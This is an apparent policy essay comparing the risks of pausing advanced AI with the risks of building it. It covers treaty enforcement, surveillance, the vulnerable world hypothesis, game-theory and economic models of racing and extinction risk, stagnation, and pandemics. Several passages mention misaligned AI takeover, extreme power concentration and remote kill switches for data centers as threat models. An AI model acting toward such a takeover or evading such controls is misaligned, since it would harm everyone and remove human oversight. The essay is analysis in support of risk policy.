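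Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be wrong. They propose banning research that makes training cheaper, which would reduce the need to monitor computers but require governments to monitor people. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

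If a government had to watch only the first 5,000, it could treat them much as it treats nuclear weapons scientists. But an important idea might come from someone else. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials who feared another discovery of that size would have a reason to watch more people. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could widen the restrictions on research immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change after 30 days.

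Monitoring would also become more intrusive if existing models could do AI research themselves. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need more of this monitoring than they expected.

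Governments may also keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently, and that rule is still in force. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private cryptography until 1996. Neither measure led to a dictatorship, so such powers can last without becoming oppressive. But it would be harder to tell when an AI ban had served its purpose, because much of the evidence that advanced AI had become safe would have to come from research that the enforcers permitted.

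People who oppose a national government can flee, publish abroad or seek help from another state. A global authority could leave its opponents nowhere to go. Under the draft treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it later if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. The treaty offers asylum to people who report secret AI projects, but that doesn't help someone who opposes the ban itself.

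### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) offers one reason preventing disaster might require watching everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't restrict such common materials, and a few people who wanted to destroy cities would be enough to cause disaster.

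According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some level almost certainly devastate civilization unless civilization has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can settle the worst conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use any weapon available.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops crimes before they happen, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two wouldn't be enough, which leaves policing and governance. Halting all technology would itself be a catastrophe, in his view, although bans on particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. As for motives, nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take for a black ball to devastate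 civilization, so he guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom described this kind of policing to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a sort of necklace with cameras facing in several directions. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to signs of danger. Bostrom also told Anderson that mass surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks".

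Bostrom doesn't say that governments should adopt surveillance and global governance now. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated them as his plan. A commenter objected that Bostrom offers only one reason in their favor, and that its strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. The essay's author admitted to using sloppy language.

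A dangerous AI system that anyone could train at home would be a black ball. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another post on the same forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is a good reply to the example of homemade nuclear bombs, but it is weaker for AI because a person who builds a misaligned system may only want to make money or cure a disease. The post also questions whether technology must keep advancing. A ban on research into algorithms and chips is meant to stop that advance, and the longer the ban works, the less reason there is to monitor home computers.

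The hypothesis also applies to building advanced AI. If the technology made it easy to create deadly pathogens, governments that never paused might decide to watch everyone.

### Caplan and Thiel on a world state

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) whether a totalitarian regime could last indefinitely. Past regimes often softened after a committed leader died and a less committed one took over. Freer and richer countries nearby also gave people, including ruling party members, reason to doubt what the regime told them. A world government would have no such neighbors and no foreign enemies, and new technology might help it find dissidents or keep its leaders alive.

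Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He admitted that these figures involve guesswork. They show how much he thinks the risk depends on having independent countries, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI treaty is to end in tyranny.

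A treaty like MIRI's would leave countries separate, with their own armies and laws. Citizens of one could still see how people lived in another. By Caplan's reasoning, this makes the danger much smaller than under a world government, unless the inspectors gradually take over ordinary policing. The two leading powers could also weaken this protection by agreeing to help each other silence critics of the ban.

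The investor Peter Thiel is more worried about how such a government would gain support. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025, he claimed that fear of catastrophe makes a world state more likely, because someone could gain power by constantly talking about disaster and promising peace and safety. He said people afraid of AI would ask for a world government that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke, and he wondered whether this would be worse than the danger it was supposed to prevent.

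Fear probably does make people accept powers they would otherwise reject, and it can do so whether or not the danger is real. But people feared nuclear war for decades, and governments responded with treaties between independent states. Thiel doesn't explain why fear of AI would create a world state when fear of nuclear weapons didn't.

### Inspection without watching everyone

Those treaties are evidence that governments can inspect dangerous technology without spying on whole populations. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved material. Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production sites for inspection, and most of their citizens never meet an inspector.

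Inspectors could begin the same way with AI, because chip production is concentrated. They could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find existing sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, and that domestic authorities could find smaller ones through sales records and interviews. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

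The comparison with nuclear weapons has two weaknesses. Making a bomb doesn't become three times cheaper each year, so nuclear inspectors can keep watching a limited number of sites. The nuclear treaty also didn't stop four countries from building weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea withdrew. If one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, four exceptions to an AI ban would be too many, so governments would be under pressure to inspect more thoroughly than they do for nuclear weapons.

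A ban that ended after five years unless governments renewed it could limit abuse, because officials would have to keep making the case for it. The draft has no expiry date. Members would meet every three years to review it, but only the council could change it, so the ban might be hard to end. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they worry that alignment could take longer, in which case a ban with an expiry date might end too soon.

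MIRI's researchers also argue that racing is more dangerous to freedom than a halt. Scher and colleagues expect that, without a halt, a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it. A government might take over the work instead. Barnett and Scher describe a national project in which the United States races for superintelligence under tight security and then uses its advantage to stop every rival. They see a high risk that this project would lock in something harmful, such as a permanent dictatorship.

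They rate the same risk as medium both under a Halt and under the present approach, which leaves AI to private companies with little regulation. This fits the later claim that racing threatens freedom far more than a Halt does only if light regulation soon gives way to something worse, as they expect.

This defense of pausing makes building look worse, but the leximin comparison already includes dictatorship resulting from a race among the possible outcomes of building, as extreme power concentration. More evidence for that outcome doesn't remove authoritarian enforcement from the possible outcomes of pausing.

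### How much coercion states would need

A pause requires less coercion if each government wants it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when pausing serves a state's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

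In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states $C$. If it wins while pausing, there is none. Racing improves the chance of winning by an amount that depends on $\sigma$, which measures uncertainty about the technology. With $s = 0.85$ as the safety level of a race and $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, two equally matched states do best to pause when the other pauses if

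$$C \ge \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1 - e^{-B}\right) - 1.$$

They do best to pause even when the other races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{2(1-s)}\left(e^{B} - 1\right) - 1.$$

These formulas give the following thresholds for $C$, in units of the value of a safe win:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
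| Winner takes all, more uncertainty ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty ($W = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.1$) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, states that put the harm from a catastrophe above 8.9 would pause without a treaty. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause as long as the other does, so they need inspections to reassure them but not penalties. Below 1.6, each prefers to race whatever the other does, so only a penalty could stop them.

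The model can also show how large that penalty must be. Suppose a state in the first row puts the cost of catastrophe at 1, equal to the value of winning. If it races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%, and its expected payoff is

$$0.82 \times (0.85 - 0.15 \times 1) \approx 0.57.$$

Pausing gives it 0.5, so an expected penalty of just over 0.07 would deter it. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the actual penalty would have to be twice that, so better inspections allow milder punishments. But 0.07 is a share of the value of winning world supremacy, and even that share might be much more than trade sanctions could cost.

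More coercion would be necessary against states that are behind. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with $W$ and $\sigma$ as in the first row. The leader would pause whatever its rival did once $C$ exceeded about 1.4, but the weaker state would keep racing against a pausing leader until $C$ exceeded about 3.6. If both estimate $C$ at 2, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. To get both to pause, a treaty would have to compensate or threaten the weaker state.

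The calculation probably makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, a state that pauses still competes, but more safely, so a joint pause still ends with one of the states building safe superintelligence. A ban that might last for decades doesn't offer that reward. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single person. In practice, a government that wants to pause may still have to force its own companies and researchers to stop, and this domestic coercion is the kind most likely to become oppressive.

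They argue that people see losing control of AI as increasingly bad, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. In one poll, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence shows widespread concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, let alone 8.9 times.

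### War over enforcement

Governments could also go to war over a ban without becoming oppressive at home. Such a war could kill millions of people, so it is a separate entry on the list of second-worst outcomes of pausing.

MIRI's draft would let any member attack a suspected project as a last resort if it had credible evidence. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Under the draft, members should also assume that any unauthorized AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. As dangerous projects became smaller, evidence about them would become less reliable, and a government would be more likely to attack the wrong site.

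Scher and colleagues mention two precedents. In 1998 a bombing campaign targeted Iraqi weapons programs after Iraq failed to cooperate with inspectors, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that refused to give up its chips could respond much more dangerously. The worst case would be if the United States or China accused the other, because the council could do nothing without both of them.

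Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a cooperative Halt and high if countries have no agreement and slow each other's AI work by threatening sabotage. But the draft treaty would use the same threats against countries that refused to join, so the low rating makes sense only if nearly every country capable of building advanced AI joins willingly.

A nuclear war over enforcing a pause would be worse for people now alive than most dictatorships, but probably less bad for freedom and total value, as long as survivors could rebuild. Building advanced AI might also lead to war, for example if a country attacked a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. War therefore belongs on the lists of second-worst outcomes for both building and pausing, if the evidence is good enough.

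### How bad the regime would be and how long it could last

Suppose enforcement does become oppressive rule. The rulers would still lack the superhuman advisers and robot armies that could make an AI dictatorship permanent. How secure they were would depend on what AI they had:

| AI available to the rulers | What it changes | What could end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| None that is useful | Little, compared with past dictatorships | Disputed succession, mutiny, mass protest, rival states |
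| Models that existed before the ban | They can read messages, recognize faces and find likely opponents with far fewer staff | The same things, though opponents would find it harder to organize |
| Advanced AI built in secret | It can replace soldiers and officials as well as informers | Misalignment, a ruler's change of mind, or rivals with equally good AI |

The middle row is the most realistic starting point, because MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. A government wouldn't need superintelligence to search everyone's messages for criticism, though it would still depend on police and soldiers who could refuse orders. Even so, such a regime could last for generations. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years without modern AI, and North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, through two successions, mostly without it.

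A dictatorship of this kind would severely reduce freedom and might kill many people, but most of humanity's future would still be intact when it ended. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. That comparison applies only to a permanent regime, so this outcome is usually milder than extreme power concentration on all four measures of badness.

The bottom row is much worse. The people who enforce a ban know where the chips are and who can use them, so they are in the best position to break it. A ruler could forbid AI research to everyone else and continue it in secret. The result would be extreme power concentration, or a misaligned takeover if alignment failed. As a safeguard, Scher and colleagues suggest letting American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centers that could permanently shut the centers down. This would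 protect against a ruler in either country acting alone, but not against the rulers of both countries cooperating.

The evidence for oppression within some countries is better than the evidence for a worldwide dictatorship. An authoritarian government could sign the treaty and use the inspections as an excuse to monitor its critics. A worldwide version requires dangerous AI to become cheap enough to justify watching everyone, the major powers to keep cooperating, and no country to remain free enough to shelter opponents. Someone who finds the evidence for the worldwide version too weak would list only the national version among the outcomes of pausing, where it would probably rank as less bad than a severe pandemic.

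## Stagnation and a pause that becomes permanent

A pause could also last for generations without producing a dictator. In the four-state example this happens in state 2, where a ban holds and progress stops, and it ranks as the best of pausing's four outcomes. People who find that ranking too generous may have any of three losses in mind:

| Outcome | What people lose | How a pause could lead to it |
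|---|---|---|
| Forgone gains from AI | Cures, longer lives and growth that only advanced AI could bring | Any long pause has this cost |
| Stagnation | Major new technology and rising incomes of every kind | Research slows for other reasons, and AI isn't available to revive it |
| Permanent ban | Any future use of advanced AI | Governments keep extending a halt that they meant to be temporary |

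Stagnation and a permanent pause can happen separately. Countries that banned advanced AI could keep inventing vaccines and rockets, and growth could end even if nobody banned anything.

### Why growth might end without advanced AI

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that stagnation is likely because discoveries become harder to make and birth rates fall as countries grow richer. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that the growth models behind this argument leave considerable uncertainty. Karnofsky also expects scientific output to stagnate further by default. In *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, he attributes this to the nature of ideas rather than to cultural decline, and lists population growth among the likeliest remedies.

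A simple model shows what a shrinking population could do. Suppose knowledge $A$ grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, $N$, and that $N$ falls at a steady rate $\eta$ from its starting value $N_0$. Then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha N_0 e^{-\eta t},$$

and knowledge can never exceed its starting level by more than a factor of $e^{\alpha N_0/\eta}$. If knowledge and incomes now grow by 2% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the limit is $e^2$, or about 7.4 times today's level. People would end up much richer than they are now, but there would be very few of them. After a thousand years, eight billion people would have dwindled to fewer than 400,000. The model also assumes that ideas get no harder to find, so the real limit could be lower.

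Growth might not restart easily either. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that the rate of innovation depends on the economy's size. If the world economy shrank to a tenth of its peak, people would make at most a tenth as many innovations each year, so any recovery would begin slowly. He allows an exception if the economy jumps to a much faster kind of growth, as it has only a few times in history.

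All this takes centuries, and birth rates could recover long before then, since groups that have more children make up a growing share of each generation. A pause wouldn't cause the decline, but it would prevent advanced AI from replacing the missing researchers. It could also make things worse if, as Bostrom fears, it caused a recession and a general pessimism in which people fought over what they already had. But MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, which could keep raising productivity for some time.

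### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Even if other technologies kept advancing, people now alive could lose most of the years they might have had if a pause lasted. Bostrom estimates this loss with a go/no-go model, in which people choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. His figure for remaining life without superintelligence is 40 years, which is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded. His figure with superintelligence is 1,400 years. It assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, so that people would live for about $1/0.0007$ years on average.

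With these figures, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. That threshold depends on how much life a successful launch would add. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 62 million a year, or 620 million over a ten-year pause. Superintelligence couldn't prevent all of them, since some people would still die in accidents and new treatments would take time to reach everyone. But Bostrom rejects the comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because refusing to play roulette is safe, while people would keep dying during a pause.

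He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a growing risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will add many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how quickly the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

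The surgery analogy leaves out that a failed launch kills everyone, whereas a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction, because humanity can have children to replace individuals who die. A commenter on Bostrom's paper also objected that counting life-years ignores patients' own wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that such a count can still inform the patient's choice.

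Bostrom's results count only people who already exist, a view he says he wouldn't endorse all things considered. He had planned a second analysis that aimed to minimize existential risk, but left it for later. He also says the models don't by themselves support any policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date and trying to change it could do harm in other ways.

### When waiting helps

Bostrom also considers launching later, after safety research has made a launch less dangerous. Let $m_0$ be the yearly rate at which people die before the launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, and $k$ the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Waiting increases life expectancy until that risk is down to

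$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and a risk that falls by 10% a year ($k \approx 0.105$), this comes to about 19%. The best time to launch is in about nine years if the risk is 50% today, and in about eight months if it is 20%.

These figures probably overstate the harm of a short delay. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. At the real death rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%. This threshold would rise over time, because the people now alive would grow older and more likely to die.

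### How a pause could be extended again and again

People who put off something unpleasant often put it off again when the new date arrives. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at getting into the cold water. A government could likewise extend a ban on AI each time it was due to end.

A pause can become permanent even if everyone's preferences are consistent, because the people in charge change. Young and healthy people have time to wait for a safer launch, so they may plan it for several decades later, when they will be old and have less to lose. By then, a new group of fairly young and healthy people will have replaced them and will also prefer to wait.

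Suppose the risk from a launch starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year. If the people in charge always have a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year, waiting another year is in their interest until the risk falls to about 11%, which takes around 150 years. Someone with a 5% chance of dying in the coming year would launch at any risk below 82%, but in this example nobody that old or ill is ever in charge.

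The pause ends in this case because the risk keeps falling. If safety research stopped making progress, waiting would no longer help, and the same people would launch at any risk below about 64%. A permanent ban therefore requires another cause, such as leaders who keep expecting progress that never comes or a public that rejects advanced AI on principle.

Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, because someone would eventually go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. MIRI's draft treaty would create such a body. The United States and China would each have a veto, so reluctance in either country could keep the ban in force. But each generation would have to keep enforcing it, perhaps against ever cheaper hardware. A ban that lasts for decades is therefore much more plausible than one that lasts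 forever.

### How much risk the gains could justify

Bostrom finds that risk aversion lengthens the best delay without changing his overall conclusions. In one of his cases, where life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50%, it lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. Economists who measure the gains from AI in terms of consumption find that risk aversion has a much larger effect.

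The economist Charles Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Tom Houlden (2024) explains the model for non-economists in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. While the AI is on, consumption grows at rate $g$ and humanity faces a yearly chance $\delta$ of extinction. Once it is off, growth stops. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying, so they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth $g/\delta$ times a year's consumption.

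American surveys put the value of a year of life at about six times yearly consumption. If $g$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 1%, people should stop when the ratio reaches ten. How soon this happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| $\gamma$ | Consumption when the AI is switched off | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
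| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, $g/\delta$ would be only five, and people should never turn the AI on.

At $\gamma = 1$, wellbeing rises with consumption without limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. At $\gamma = 2$, wellbeing has an upper limit. On Houlden's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. If the alternative is staying at today's level, an immediate jump to infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most $1 - 6/7$, or about 14%.

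In Jones's model, growth stops without AI, so the alternative to AI is stagnation. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. This shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another it makes it best never to turn the AI on, though the effect is modest in most of his cases. The argument for taking risks with AI is therefore weaker if a pause means only giving up the gains from AI than if it means stagnation.

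Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that could do all valuable work better than people. They compare normal growth of 1.75% a year with a launch that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30%. With future wellbeing discounted by 3% a year, the highest risk worth taking is:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
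| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They consider values above 1 the most realistic. At 1.5, replacing normal growth with no growth raises the acceptable risk only from 0.28% to 0.38%, so on this view stagnation is a fairly small loss.

However, the lowest figures depend on an odd implicit assumption that current consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, which leaves little for growth to improve. If consumption were 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk at 1.5 would be about 9%.

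Bostrom's threshold is so much higher mainly because he counts extra years of life, while Growiec and Prettner count only consumption. A tenfold rise in income may add little to a comfortable life, but a second healthy century could be worth nearly as much as the first. Jones's results support this explanation, since he finds that people should accept much more risk when AI reduces death rates as well as increasing growth.

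### Whether stagnation could be pausing's second-worst outcome

If the world stayed as it is today, it would keep its faults, including many undemocratic governments. But nobody would lose freedoms they now have or die earlier than they otherwise would, and a later generation could still change course. For people now alive, this would be far better than a dictatorship or a severe pandemic.

The lost chance of a longer life doesn't make stagnation worse than a disaster such as a pandemic, because people lose that chance in every outcome of a lasting pause. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity at random would reduce average remaining life from 40 years to 36, and the survivors would still not have advanced AI. Stagnation could be worse only if the pause would have ended after the other disaster. For example, a pandemic might frighten governments into lifting the ban, and the survivors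 could then live for centuries.

Permanence matters even more to someone who cares about total value. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and if humanity could otherwise have settled other star systems, staying on Earth would lose nearly all the potential value. Stagnation would then be much worse than a pandemic from which humanity recovers, and could be the second-worst outcome. But this is true only if progress stops forever, or if a permanent ban on AI also keeps people from settling space. A thousand-year pause would take up only a millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

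Stagnation also ranks low when judged by the years of life that people now alive would lose. Someone who could have lived 1,400 years would lose all of them in an extinction today and 1,360 by dying an ordinary death in 40 years, so by this measure stagnation is 97% as bad as extinction. Stagnation is still better than extinction unless those 40 years are worth nothing.

That view would also make the normal deaths of every past generation as bad as extinction. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if earlier generations had reasoned only about their own lifespans, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

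### Why the expected-value argument doesn't work under leximin

Bostrom's go/no-go argument depends on weighing a large gain by its probability, and leximin uses neither the probability nor the size of the gain. The following example adds a state in which everyone dies whatever we choose, so that the worst outcomes tie. The numbers are average years of remaining life:

| State | Launch | Never launch |
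|---|---|---|
| Extinction happens either way | 0 | 0 |
| A launch would kill everyone, and a ban would prevent it | 0 | 40 |
| A launch would succeed | 1,400 | 40 |

If the first two states each have a 1% chance, launching gives people 1,372 years on average and never launching gives them just under 40. Leximin still ranks never launching higher, because the second-worst outcome is 40 years without a launch and 0 with one.

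Launching would win if the middle state were impossible, perhaps because secret projects would get around any ban. The second comparison would then be between 1,400 years and 40. But launching would also win if success gave people only 41 years, because leximin depends only on which life is longer.

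## Catastrophes that advanced AI might have prevented

A long pause could leave people facing a disaster that advanced AI would have stopped. In state 4 of the four-state example, the second-worst outcome of pausing is an engineered pandemic. Nuclear war is the other main candidate for such a disaster. Either could also cause a permanent collapse of civilization, which would be far worse for anyone who cares about future generations.

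Surveys of experts can help us judge whether these disasters are plausible enough to count.

### How likely these disasters are

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study, researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5%. The superforecasters said 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

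In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and the median expert put it at 0.3%. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only epidemics started by a lone attacker. It estimates that AI could raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

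The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, covers much larger disasters, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a disaster from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI.

Researchers don't agree on how many deaths make a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* mentions one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10% of the population, about 80 times as many. None of the surveys above sets its threshold near the four billion deaths that Greenblatt expects on average from a misaligned takeover. Someone who ranks a pandemic below a takeover because of its death toll therefore needs evidence for a pandemic that kills billions, and there is much less of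 it than for one that kills a million.

Earlier estimates disagree about which danger is greatest. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The median expert gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, while the superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. Both groups evidently thought most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

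### How risk builds up during a pause

If a disaster has the same small chance $h$ of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-hT}.$$

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set the present risk of a human-made existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. They take this figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, who assumed it in 2007 and did not measure it. The table compares it with yearly rates that match the survey answers:

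| Yearly risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% (existential catastrophe, Stern) | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.24% (nuclear catastrophe, experts) | 2.4% | 11.5% | 22% |
| 0.3% (human-caused epidemic, experts) | 3.0% | 14% | 26% |

The yearly risk may also rise, as Bostrom expects. If it started at 0.1% and grew by 2% a year, the total risk would be about 8% over 50 years and 27% over 100. Natural disasters add very little to this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters wiping out humanity in any year is less than 1 in 870,000.

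Pausing would account for only part of this risk, because people who build AI face the same dangers until it arrives and starts to help. Suppose advanced AI would take ten years to develop and would then halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. At the experts' rate, the risk over 50 years would be about 7% if people built it and 11.5% if they paused, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points.

### Whether civilization would recover

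MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people would probably rebuild civilization even after a disaster that killed 99% of them. The remaining 80 million or so, many with useful skills, would still have books, domesticated crops and buildings full of metal. His main worry is that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal, so industrializing a second time could be harder.

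The population could take a long time to return to its former size. Growing by 1% a year, a population of 80 million would reach eight billion after about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the pace before industrialization, it would take about 4,600 years. Even 4,600 years is a tiny part of a future that could last a billion years.

History provides only indirect evidence about whether civilization would survive a catastrophe that killed most people. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans without ending European civilization, but no disaster has ever killed most people everywhere. A nuclear war could also ruin harvests for years, and survivors might fight over the remaining food. If they lost technical skills before teaching them to their children, books might not be enough to recover those skills.

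Recovery would also bring back old dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If each repetition lasted a century and carried a 0.1% risk each year, ten repetitions would bring the total risk to 63%.

For anyone who ranks outcomes by total value, permanent collapse replaces the ordinary pandemic as the second-worst outcome of pausing if such a collapse is plausible and advanced AI would have prevented it. Based on MacAskill's arguments, a very high death toll probably wouldn't cause permanent collapse without something more, such as lasting damage to the climate or soil.

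### What advanced AI would have to do

A disaster that happens during a pause isn't necessarily a result of the pause. Maskin's rule lets the chooser delete any state in which both options turn out equally badly, so it matters what would have happened if people had built advanced AI:

| What happens | Which option it counts against |
|---|---|
| A pandemic kills the same number of people either way | Neither |
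| A pandemic strikes either way, but advanced AI would have produced a vaccine in time | Pausing |
| Advanced AI helps attackers make a pathogen they could not have made without it | Building |

A pandemic that strikes before advanced AI could have been ready belongs in the first row. The states also need careful wording, because a state can't depend on the choice to build or pause. "Someone can make a deadly pathogen with existing tools and intends to release it" is a better state than "An engineered pandemic is coming", which would depend on the choice if attackers could succeed only with the help of advanced AI.

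A disaster counts against pausing only if we can identify a specific way advanced AI would have prevented the harm. Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, advise leaders on the consequences of major decisions and help them coordinate to avoid war.

The case that advanced AI might have prevented a catastrophe is strongest for pandemics, because AI already helps with some of the work of fighting them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used AI models of proteins during the Covid pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. More advanced AI might notice an outbreak sooner or design a vaccine faster. But people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them, which would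 limit the time saved unless AI could speed up those steps too.

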